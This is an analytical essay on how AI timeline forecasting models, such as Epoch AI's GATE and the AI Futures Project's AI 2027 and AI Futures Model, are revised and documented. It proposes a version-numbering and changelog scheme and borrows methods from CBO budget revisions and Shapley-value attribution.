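Epoch AI published *GATE* in March 2025, with a website where users can change the parameters and policies. The arXiv version number covers only the paper's text, and Epoch AI can change the model on the website without updating the paper.

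The website's documentation, also by Epoch AI, covers the model's structure and default parameters. Its overview has no version number or date, although Epoch AI promises later in the documentation that "future versions" will treat productivity growth, which GATE currently holds constant, more realistically. If Epoch AI puts a new version at the same address, a reader who follows an old citation could get a different predicted date with every visible setting unchanged.

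The documentation's text also contradicts its equations in two places. The first concerns an optional setting, the "R&D wedge", which reduces investment in research to reflect that investors don't receive all of its benefits. The text says a wedge of 5 cuts investment "by 1/5th", but the equation divides it by 5, which is a cut of four fifths. The second is an example in which a year's investment in ordinary capital equals the entire existing stock. The text says around 70% is lost to adjustment costs, but the equation gives about 27%, so the writer may have confused the share lost with the share kept. Both mistakes are probably in the explanation, not the program. But if Epoch AI corrects them without a changelog, users won't know whether the model changed too.

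GATE's AGI date needs to be cited as carefully as the Full Takeoff Model's. The AI Futures Project reports that a run "with GATE's median parameters" gives AGI in 2034. A full citation would add the date of access and a saved copy of the settings. Users who move a training requirement from one model to the other also have to convert it, because Davidson's baseline is 2022 algorithms and GATE's is 2025 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10^36 FLOP in Davidson's units would be about 4 × 10^34 in GATE's.

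### Openly provisional work

In fairness, these were research outputs of individuals and small teams, who labelled them as provisional. Cotra called her report informal and warned in 2022 that her new numbers would probably be volatile. Davidson described *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* as a draft. Epoch AI invited comments on the Full Takeoff Model's code. In the GATE documentation, it acknowledged that one simplifying assumption, a single training run that lasts for the whole simulation, is "clearly false", and explained why it should make little difference. The researchers also shared enough for outsiders to put in new numbers, which let Crox show that much of the Full Takeoff Model's late date came from its inputs.

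Readers still relied on these drafts. The essay *Biological Anchors* remarks that a 169-page report likely to affect millions of dollars in funding is, in a sense, formal whatever its author calls it. A "work in progress" label warns readers that the model may change, but it doesn't help them find the version behind a number they have already used. Epoch AI could have marked a commit and saved a copy of the spreadsheet on the day Davidson's report came out, without tidying the code or claiming it was finished.

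## From the AI 2027 model to the AI Futures Model

Biological anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE were largely left for others to update with new numbers. The AI Futures Project has revised its own timeline models at least five times since April 2025 and has usually published its reasons. Readers can follow these changes in more detail, but it is harder to tell which versions they can still run.

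### The two models behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story with technical supplements. In the story, AI systems that write code begin to speed up AI research, pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. One of its co-authors announced the launch on the blog Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

One supplement predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman coder as an AI that is as productive as an AI company's whole programming staff would be if the company had 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

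The supplement contained two models. The simpler one, "time horizon extension", started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose 10 years of work and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. The horizon grew either exponentially or "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The table shows how long it would take to reach each forecaster's chosen horizon under each type of growth, assuming 167 working hours in a month and no AI help with research.

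| Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but with shrinking doubling times, reaching it takes only eight months longer. The doubling times (4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on) add up to 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite, whatever its starting value. The full model then shortened all of these times because it assumed that better AI would speed up research.

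The forecasters preferred the second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then extended time horizons to a lower threshold and added estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large and complex code.

With the group's own parameters, the models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. With parameters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the median was 2032.

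### A critique and an unannounced update

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both models. Much of it disputes the evidence for the superexponential curve, but several complaints concern documentation.

AI 2027 explained the early-2027 date in a side note with a curve of rising time horizons, and Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its authors, later shared versions with new data points added. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also showed one AI system's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest systems. When titotal asked about the curve, Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced it and that it was meant to give only a rough sense of the forecast. He then plotted real runs of the model that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed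 that the published curve did not represent them well. Seeing new data points land near the curve had therefore taught people little about the model.

The second complaint concerns a curve in the supplement, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, that put the likely date for matching the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The program never used this curve. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the curve had "informed" those choices. titotal at first called the omission a falsehood, but withdrew the word in a marked correction after finding the chosen dates in one of the supplement's tables. Even so, a reader could easily have assumed that the curve fed into the result. The ODD protocol warns modellers about this and tells them to describe what the program does.

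A label was also misleading. In the "exponential" case, horizons still grew faster than exponentially once the program added the speed-up from AI research.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days and paid titotal $500 under a bounty scheme for finding mistakes. They promised to fix the graph and explain the "exponential" case and the adjusted RE-Bench dates more clearly. They also agreed to drop one argument for superexponential growth, because titotal had shown that, if valid, it would count against such growth. They conceded that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, since it was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizons.

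Lifland and Kokotajlo did not accept titotal's broader criticism that a model needs either a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to past data before anyone relies on it. They answered that some important factors have no data yet, so a forecaster must either guess their size or leave them out, and that theirs was still the least bad model available. Better documentation can show readers which numbers are guesses, though it can't settle this disagreement. Lifland acknowledged that readers of the supplement were not told prominently how much it relied on guesses.

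The critique was already partly out of date when it appeared. Lifland had put a revised model on the website, with medians of 2029 and 2030, without announcing it, and titotal noticed it only after writing most of the article about the original. The revised model added equations for research labour that the supplement did not yet explain. Lifland apologised for the quiet update and added that other members of the team had not reviewed the new model in depth. For a while, the AI 2027 team, titotal and visitors to the website could each have meant a different model by "the AI 2027 model".

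At first Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the critique would not move their overall median significantly. Lifland later struck this out and wrote that it plausibly would. In July he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model as one of two reasons.

Anyone could run the original program, which had only about 300 lines. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median of 2035, which led titotal to look more closely at the superexponential curve. That weakness would have been much harder to find without public code.

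### The rebuild of December 2025

The AI Futures Model replaced both models and the group's separate takeoff model. It uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The program works out how the horizon has grown with effective compute and extends that relationship to the horizon each forecaster requires. A second curve gives the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute, reaching 100% at the Automated Coder. As AI does more of the coding, the company can run experiments faster, although its computing power limits how many it can run. After the Automated Coder milestone, the most important quantity is research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. Progress then depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

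The AI Futures Project explained the change in dates by comparing runs of the old and new models that used Lifland's median parameters. The old time horizon model gave a date of January 2027 for the superhuman coder with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. The group broke down the gap of about five years between the new date and the old superexponential one, because the new model's median parameters also imply superexponential growth.

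| Cause | Delay | Details |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year | Mostly for time horizons; 0.6 years because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected |
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | About 2 years | Diminishing returns to research, and a smaller boost from early AI systems |
| New input series | About 1 year | Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff |
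| Computing power for experiments | About 1 year | The old model counted only labour |

About three of the five years therefore came from equations and code. Part of the two-year item came from an assumption that nobody in the group had noticed. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, the gain shrinks over time because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

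The rest of that item concerns the AI systems that come before the superhuman coder. In the old model, a system with half the required growth in effective compute, counted in powers of ten, got half the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder made research 16 times as fast, for example, that system would make it 4 times as fast. The new model gives these earlier systems much smaller speed-ups. The AI Futures Project attributes half of this difference to a bug in the old program and half to the choice of an optimistic formula.

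titotal had criticised this part of the model in June. Run backwards, the old equation implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's effect was 3% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had not had time to study this objection and that the speed-ups seemed reasonable. The bug they later found may have been a different fault, but titotal had pointed to the part of the model that turned out to matter most.

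This breakdown is better than most changelogs because it separates errors from changes of opinion and gives the size of each effect. However, the rounded figures cover only one person's parameters and the simpler of the two old models. The shift would have been smaller against the other model, benchmarks and gaps, which had a median of December 2028. Each item's share may also depend on the order in which the modellers made the changes, as it did in Crox's rerun of the Full Takeoff Model, and the group gives only one set of figures in its announcement.

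The rebuild also made a fast takeoff less likely. In the old model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 6 months, the second would take 4.2, and infinitely many doublings would take 20 months in total. With the new median parameters, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste is improving, so the second would take 7.2 months. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the new model's runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model. Growth in computing power also speeds up a takeoff in the new model, whereas the old model held computing power constant.

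On 8 January 2026, nine days after publication, the AI Futures Project corrected two figures and the text that described them. Dated notes in the post explain that the forecast for the superhuman coder moved slightly later and that takeoff became a bit slower. The notes don't include the old values, so readers who copied a number in the first week can tell from them that it is out of date, but not how much it changed.

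In December, Kokotajlo also listed what would change his mind. He would shorten his timelines if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026 and lengthen them if it only doubled. If he had a reliable trend in coding uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI), he would re-estimate his parameters and perhaps rebuild the model around it. The group added coding uplift in August 2026, and readers can see from the December list that it had named the measure before seeing which way it pointed. Kokotajlo also mentioned private information that favoured shorter timelines, which readers could not check.

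### How newspapers misread the dates

Before the new model existed, commentators had begun to treat a later median as a withdrawal of the forecast. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in AI 2027 and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as proof that AGI would not arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2028 had not guaranteed arrival in 2027, and a median around 2030 doesn't rule it out. Marcus had argued since the scenario's launch that such an early date was very unlikely. The new median gave him some support, but much less than his title implies.

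In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecast had been delayed, this time citing the new model. The AI Futures Project sorts the newspapers' mistakes into three groups.

| Mistake | Publications, according to the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
| Implying that the group had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with a new median or median-parameter run | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
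| Presenting the website's default dates as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The third mistake happened because the website opened with Lifland's parameters, which give later dates than Kokotajlo's. A note at the top left of the page said so, but Kokotajlo was much better known as the face of AI 2027, and reporters attributed the dates to him.

A fair comparison of forecasts uses the same person, statistic and milestone. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Both medians moved later, so the newspapers were right about the direction of the change.

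The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It published a table with all three statistics for each forecast, added a paragraph on uncertainty to AI 2027, and made Kokotajlo's parameters the website's default. These changes should prevent the same confusion, but default dates cited from early January and from February may come from different forecasters.

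### The updates of April and August 2026

In April the AI Futures Project changed the model's data and parameters but kept its structure. It added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, but did not say whether it used values from before or after METR's March correction. Both forecasters assumed faster growth because of the new horizons, and Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he requires for an Automated Coder. Their medians for TED-AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved about a year and a half earlier.

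The April update reports that Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, but the December announcement had put it at mid-2032. The half-year discrepancy is small compared with his uncertainty, but it is a quarter of the two-year shift that a reader would calculate from the two posts.

The August revision moved the dates less, although it changed much more. The group added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Each forecaster assigned weights to the three methods, and the program combined the results using those weights.

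The AI Futures Project explained the uplift method with a simple model that readers can check by hand. The model subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that a programmer who gets no benefit from AI counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026, that the remainder doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If he had used 32, the full model's median value for the required uplift, the date would have been about September 2028. His overall forecast was earlier than both, partly because growth speeds up in the full model as AI automates more coding.

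The group gave sources for these inputs, so readers can judge how solid they are. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 1.25 and, about seven months later, 4, which implies that the part of the uplift above 1 doubled every two months. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Some other evidence was not public, including a private estimate by Greenblatt and a forthcoming evaluation of research taste.

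The group documented its structural change well. It published charts showing how the new equations for training runs affected the results under both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters, so readers can separate the effect of the equations from the effect of new opinions. It also listed the old and new values of Lifland's two research-taste parameters. It did not say how much the approximation it removed from the code had changed earlier forecasts. Halstead, who joined the forecasters in August, noted that nobody had updated the input series for computing power and labour since December and that he now expected more investment.

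Lifland and colleagues gave each forecaster's uncertainty as well as his median for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians span a little over two years, while the 90% dates span forty years. Reporting only one median would hide most of the forecasters' disagreement.

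The group also compares actual events with the AI 2027 scenario. In April it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%. AI progress may have accelerated in between, but the group had also changed its method. It dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and it began to estimate the speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately. The group described these changes in its August post but did not include an estimate using the old method, which would have shown how much the changes affected the result.

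### The November update

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project published its response five days later. Lifland and colleagues warned at the start that they had hurried because the topic was urgent and that the modelling might contain errors. They thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions, and asked readers to report mistakes.

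METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. The group used METR's estimates to derive the factor of 1.7 with which it filtered the model's runs. This roughly matches METR's more exact estimate of 1.9, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The same arithmetic turns METR's range into factors from about 1.2 to 2.6, and a filter at 1.2 would have kept very different runs from a filter at 1.7.

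The main forecast was now for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all of a company's AI research better than its human staff. The filtered model was one of six methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained per point on Epoch's Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
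| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if AI can keep speeding itself up through software alone |

Several of these methods use data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Publishing all of them was still useful, because a reader who distrusts the filter can see that simpler methods also point to 2027 or 2028.

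All the forecasters now thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi. The forecasters gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also looked for reasons why their model had predicted so little acceleration by November. They considered wrong parameters and missing equations but reached no firm conclusion, and they called the analysis highly preliminary.

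The new comparison with AI 2027 also needs care. In August the group judged that reality was behind the scenario, but in November it wrote that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead. These statements can both be true, because the first averages many measures and the second covers only the speed-up of research by AI. However, that measure was among the furthest behind in August, and its apparent leap in under three months is due in large part to METR's estimate.

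Outsiders can examine only part of the evidence for that estimate. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Zvi notes that the redacted parts include the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, called for far more and better concrete evidence. A government could one day require such evidence, but for now METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission.

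Naam was more sceptical, based on data from OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete there with 80% success grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published anything as detailed. The two sides disagree partly about which evidence to trust. METR's estimate is based mainly on scores on well-specified tests, which may rise faster than performance on messy work. OpenAI's data comes from real work but doesn't cover progress at Anthropic. Publishing the redacted findings would do more to resolve this disagreement than revising the model again.

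People who accept METR's report still disagree about how much it should change forecasts. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the move towards shorter timelines but worries that some people are taking it too far. He thinks forecasters could have made much of this change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace.

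### What an outsider can still check

The table follows the headline forecasts through the revisions. Each figure is a median after the forecaster's own adjustments.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 | January 2030 |
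| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows progress | 2027 | 2027 |

Plotting the last two columns as a line would join three different milestones. The superhuman coder has to be more efficient than the Automated Coder, and the Superhuman AI Researcher must also have the research taste of the best humans. Lifland's change from 2030 to 2027 in the last row is therefore bigger than it looks, because the 2027 date refers to a harder milestone.

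The group also publishes the forecasters' medians for AGI back to 2018. This is unusually candid, because the medians show Kokotajlo moving from 2070 to 2027 in about five years. The earliest values are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070 median comes from a 30% probability he once gave for 2040, and his entry for November 2020 refers to a "point of no return" instead of AGI. If a source gave only a year, the group plotted the middle of that year. Lifland admits that he has forgotten why he changed his mind in January 2024 and again that summer. Writing down the reasons at the time would have prevented this, and changes since April 2025 have usually come with a written explanation.

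The most useful recent addition is a set of dated forecast pages. Each page's address includes the forecaster's name and a date, as with Kokotajlo's page for 16 August 2026. Lifland and colleagues linked to that page when they wrote in November that Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Readers could therefore check the claim even though the forecast had since changed.

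Other parts of the record change in place. In August the group decided that its forecasts would assume no deliberate slowdown, and it edited the supplementary materials to match. The August post explains the edit, but a reader who goes straight to the supplementary materials may not see the explanation and could wrongly apply the new assumption to a forecast from December. Copies of the same post can also differ. Chinese AI systems are about 7 months behind the leading American ones in the blog version of the August post, but 4 months behind in Lifland and colleagues' copy on the forum LessWrong, which also gives a different argument for why the gap is close to the scenario. The blog page was last modified two days after publication, so the forum probably preserves an earlier draft. The forecast doesn't use this figure, but copies could also differ on a figure that it does use.

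The AI 2027 program was public from the start, so titotal could compare the original with Lifland's revision. For the AI Futures Model, the December, April and August posts link to a website that explains the equations and lets visitors change the parameters, but none gives a version number for the model or names a release of its code. The website solves the equations on its own server, according to one of its developers, so visitors get whatever code is installed there that day. Someone who enters Lifland's December 2025 parameters will be running a program that has since gained new equations for training runs and lost an approximation. If the result differs from December's, the visitor can't tell whether the cause is a mistyped parameter or the newer code. A dated page preserves the old result for comparison, but rerunning the old model would also require the December code and input series.

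## What the cases share, and a version record for AI forecasting models

After the August 2026 revision of the AI Futures Model, readers could still look up a forecast from December 2025, but they might not be able to rerun the program that produced it. Other fields have rules that would prevent this, but none has a complete set for a model whose authors revise it every few months.

### Where the rules agree and where they conflict

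| | ODD protocol | Economics packages | *Geoscientific Model Development* | Semantic versioning with a changelog | COVID-19 Forecast Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Full, in words | README for the files | Full, in the paper | Public interface only | Under 200 characters |
| Code | Optional | Required | Exact version required | A release never changes | Not stored |
| Data | Described, not archived | Required unless restricted | Required | Not covered | Counts as known on the day |
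| Version name | Not required | DOI for each deposit | In the paper's title | Three-part number | Date of the forecast only |
| Reason for a change | In a delta-ODD | Changelog of the package | New paper | Changelog | Optional note |
| Who enforces it | Mostly nobody | Data editors | Journal editors | Mostly nobody | A program and the organisers |
| Later revision | Possible | An exception | Expected | Expected | New forecast every week |

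All the rules except ODD's preserve the old version when modellers publish a new one. None of the five explicitly requires modellers to state how much a revision changed the main result. That omission makes sense in economics, where an article's numbers should stay the same, and in software, where a library has no main result. But readers of a forecast usually want to know the size of that change first.

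The strictest rules all apply where submissions can be rejected. Journal editors can refuse a paper, and the hub's program could reject a file. AI forecasters mostly publish on their own websites, where nobody can reject their work, so a record for AI forecasts has to require little enough work that they will keep it voluntarily.

The rules conflict over corrections. Fixing the toy model's program, which had used one delay twice, moved the median from 2028 to 2032. A software developer would call the fix a patch. The American Economic Association's journals would treat it as a substantive change to the package, and *Geoscientific Model Development* would ask for a new paper. A forecaster can't follow all three, but can adopt their shared practice of leaving the faulty version online and publishing the corrected one next to it.

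They also conflict over timing. An economics package belongs to one article and may wait weeks for a check, whereas the AI Futures Project responded to METR's November report in five days. The conflict mostly disappears if forecasters freeze a separate package for each published forecast and use version numbers to connect the packages. A checker can then rerun a forecast after publication while the modellers work on the next one.

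### What others have proposed

*We need Git for AI Timelines*, a post written soon after the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, calls for a shared Git repository where each forecaster would keep a small text file with a probability distribution for an agreed milestone. Forecasters who changed their minds would commit a new file and give the reason in the commit message. According to the post, quarterly updates combine too many changes, and Kokotajlo's explanation for lowering his required time horizon amounts to having been "impressed" by one AI system.

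A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group could make small updates on its existing website whenever it liked, but was wary of committing to something that "might prove to be a pain".

Small commits would make it easier to see what moved a forecast, but they would also record more false alarms. The post estimates that 80% time horizons were doubling every 34 to 40 days, based on 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and an assumed 240 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had not yet evaluated. One commenter objected that the jump might come from a one-time increase in the system's size. A forecaster who had committed the new doubling time at once might have had to reverse it. The proposed file would also contain only the forecast and the reason for it, not the code, data and parameter settings needed to rerun a model.

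*The Zoltar forecast archive* (2020) describes the database that later copied the COVID-19 hub's forecasts, and it covers some of what the Git proposal leaves out. Every forecast in the archive must include its model, the date the forecast starts from and the time the archive registered it. Forecasters may add a data version date so that others can return to the data as they stood then. These dates can differ, as in one of the archive's examples, where the forecast officially starts on a Monday but the modellers may use data that arrive up to two weeks later.

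Definitions can have versions too. One open-source dictionary of AI terms had numbered releases, and forecasters could cite the release number in a prediction so that anyone scoring it later would know which definition applied.

### A record for one forecast

The table combines these ideas in a version record, filled in for Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast. The numbering rule, the required statement of the shift and the choice of fields are new proposals that no forecasting group has tried.

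| Field | Precedent | Kokotajlo, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Geoscience journals; the rule is new | 2.0.0 |
| Archived code, kind of run and seed | Economics and geoscience journals | No release of the code named |
| Parameter setting | The AI Futures Project's dated pages | daniel-08-16-26 |
| Data date | Zoltar | December 2025 for computing power and labour |
| Event and conditions | COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Automated Coder, if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
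| Model output | COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Median of about December 2027 |
| All-things-considered forecast | The AI Futures Project's posts | Median of November 2027 |
| Shift since the last version | New | About seven months earlier, under a different condition |
| Effect of each change | The AI Futures Project's December 2025 breakdown | Shown only for the new training-run equations |
| Private evidence | Rules on restricted data in economics | An estimate by Ryan Greenblatt |

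The data date is optional in Zoltar but should be required here. Someone who sees only the forecast date would assume that all the inputs were from August, when some were eight months old.

The model output needs its own line in the record because the forecasters adjusted it in different ways. Kokotajlo moved the date one month earlier after comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found these figures overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. With only the published 60% for comparison, anyone who reran the program would wrongly conclude that the rerun had failed.

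### A numbering rule and its failures

Under the proposed rule, modellers raise the first number when they change the model's structure, redefine a milestone or change the conditions of the forecast. They raise the second for new data or parameter values, and the third when they correct code that did not match its description. If a release contains several kinds of change, they raise the number for the highest-ranking one. When the first number changes, readers should read the explanation before subtracting the old date from the new one.

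Modellers have to distinguish a redefined milestone from a new estimate of what the milestone requires. *We need Git for AI Timelines* describes Kokotajlo's move from three years of work to one as a change of definition. Under the rule, it is a change of parameter, because the milestone stayed the same and he changed only his estimate of the time horizon it requires.

The table applies the rule to the AI Futures Model, with the December 2025 release as 1.0.0.

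| Update | Main reason for the number | Version | Shift in Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | New data and parameters | 1.1.0 | About two years earlier |
| August 2026 | New equations and a new condition | 2.0.0 | About five months earlier |
| November 2026 | Filter based on new evidence | 2.1.0 | About three years earlier, for the Superhuman AI Researcher |

The rule correctly gives only the August update a new first number, because that update changed what the dates meant. But August also had the smallest of the three shifts, and Lifland and colleagues introduced their post about it by saying that their timelines "got slightly shorter". A reader who skipped the minor releases would have missed about five years of movement across two milestones, so every entry has to state the shift next to the version number.

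The August update combined new structure, new parameters, a new condition and code changes, but readers can tell from the number 2.0.0 only that at least one of these changes was major. Removing the approximation about AI's current contribution could count as either a patch or new structure. When a change is hard to classify, modellers should choose the higher number, because warning readers unnecessarily does less harm than failing to warn them.

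A single version number also can't describe the model's settings when different people choose their own parameters. In August, Lifland changed two parameters for research taste and Kokotajlo left his unchanged. Readers can identify each setting by citing the group's dated label together with the model, as in "AI Futures Model 2.0.0, Kokotajlo's setting of 16 August 2026".

The AI Futures Project confused readers when it replaced Lifland's parameters with Kokotajlo's as the website's default. Visitors saw different dates, although neither the model nor anyone's parameter settings had changed. This kind of change gets no version number, but the changelog should still mention it.

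### How the Congressional Budget Office explains a revision

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects federal spending, revenue and deficits over the next decade for the US Congress, assuming that current laws generally stay in place. Swagel (2026), CBO's director, presented the latest projections to a Senate subcommittee in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* and divided the change since January 2025 among three causes. The more exact figures below come from *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026) by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a budget watchdog.

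| | Deficit for 2026–2035, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| January 2025 projection | 21,758 |
| Legislative changes | +3,427 |
| Economic changes | +704 |
| Technical changes | −2,747 |
| February 2026 projection | 23,142 |

The new projections run to 2036, but the comparison covers only the ten years that both sets include. AI forecasters should likewise compare the same milestone, person and statistic in both versions.

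The "technical" category is the weakest part of the scheme. CBO uses it for any revision that comes from neither new laws nor changes in its economic forecast. It therefore includes higher tariffs, which most people would call a policy, because the administration raised them without a new law. The category also combines large effects that partly cancel out. According to CRFB, higher revenue, mainly from tariffs, reduced the projected deficit by $4,246 billion, while higher spending, mainly on health care and veterans, increased it by $1,968 billion.

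CBO also breaks down the same revision by policy. The 2025 reconciliation act, a large tax and spending law, added $4.7 trillion to deficits, administrative action on immigration added $0.5 trillion, and higher tariffs removed $3.0 trillion. The total change was $1.4 trillion, so everything else must have removed about $0.8 trillion. The $4.7 trillion for one act is higher than the $3.4 trillion for all new laws in the first breakdown because it includes the act's effects on the economy, which the first breakdown counts separately.

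A category's size can also change when the accounting rules change. CBO (2001) attributed all of the error in its projections of discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, to legislation, although CBO had previously assigned small portions to economic and technical causes. By contrast, CBO (2017) removed the estimated effects of new laws before classing nearly all of the remaining average error as technical. Some events don't fit any of the three categories. CRFB's *What Else is New?* suggests the label "judicial change" for a Supreme Court ruling that let states opt out of an expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

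For AI forecasts, four categories would be more useful: new evidence, changed judgement, changed method and changed definition. The AI Futures Project made a rough division of this kind when it attributed more of its December 2025 shift to modelling than to new evidence. Modellers should also name the largest change within each category, so that a change as important as the tariffs isn't hidden in a total.

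CBO's practice of posting notes on small corrections is easy to copy. Between 26 February and 25 March 2026, CBO reposted the report or its data files four times, each time with a dated note. In the 4 March note, CBO said the corrections don't affect any number in the report.

### How to divide a shift among several changes

Even with clear categories, it can be hard to say how much each change contributed. Suppose change A alone would move the median one year later and change B alone would move it two years later, but together they move it five years later. The two extra years arise only when both changes are made, and the usual method of adding one change at a time attributes both to whichever change is added second.

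| Order | Years due to A | Years due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 4 |
| B, then A | 3 | 2 |
| Average of both orders | 2 | 3 |

The average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. He devised it to divide the gains of cooperation among the players of a game. The shares always add up to the total, and a change that never makes a difference gets a share of zero. With two changes, the method splits the extra two years equally between them. This is a fair convention, but no observation could show that A caused exactly one of those years.

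With more changes, modellers average each one's effect over every possible order. They only need to run each combination of changes once, because different orders share the same combinations. Five changes have 120 orders but only 32 combinations, counting the one with no changes. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, so modellers with a slow program would have to group the small changes together.

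In his April 2026 update, for example, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years of work to one. The table shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from 70 minutes to each requirement, assuming a constant doubling time and 167 working hours in a month.

| Doubling time | Three years of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
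| 5.5 months | 67.8 months | 59.1 months |
| 4 months | 49.3 months | 43.0 months |

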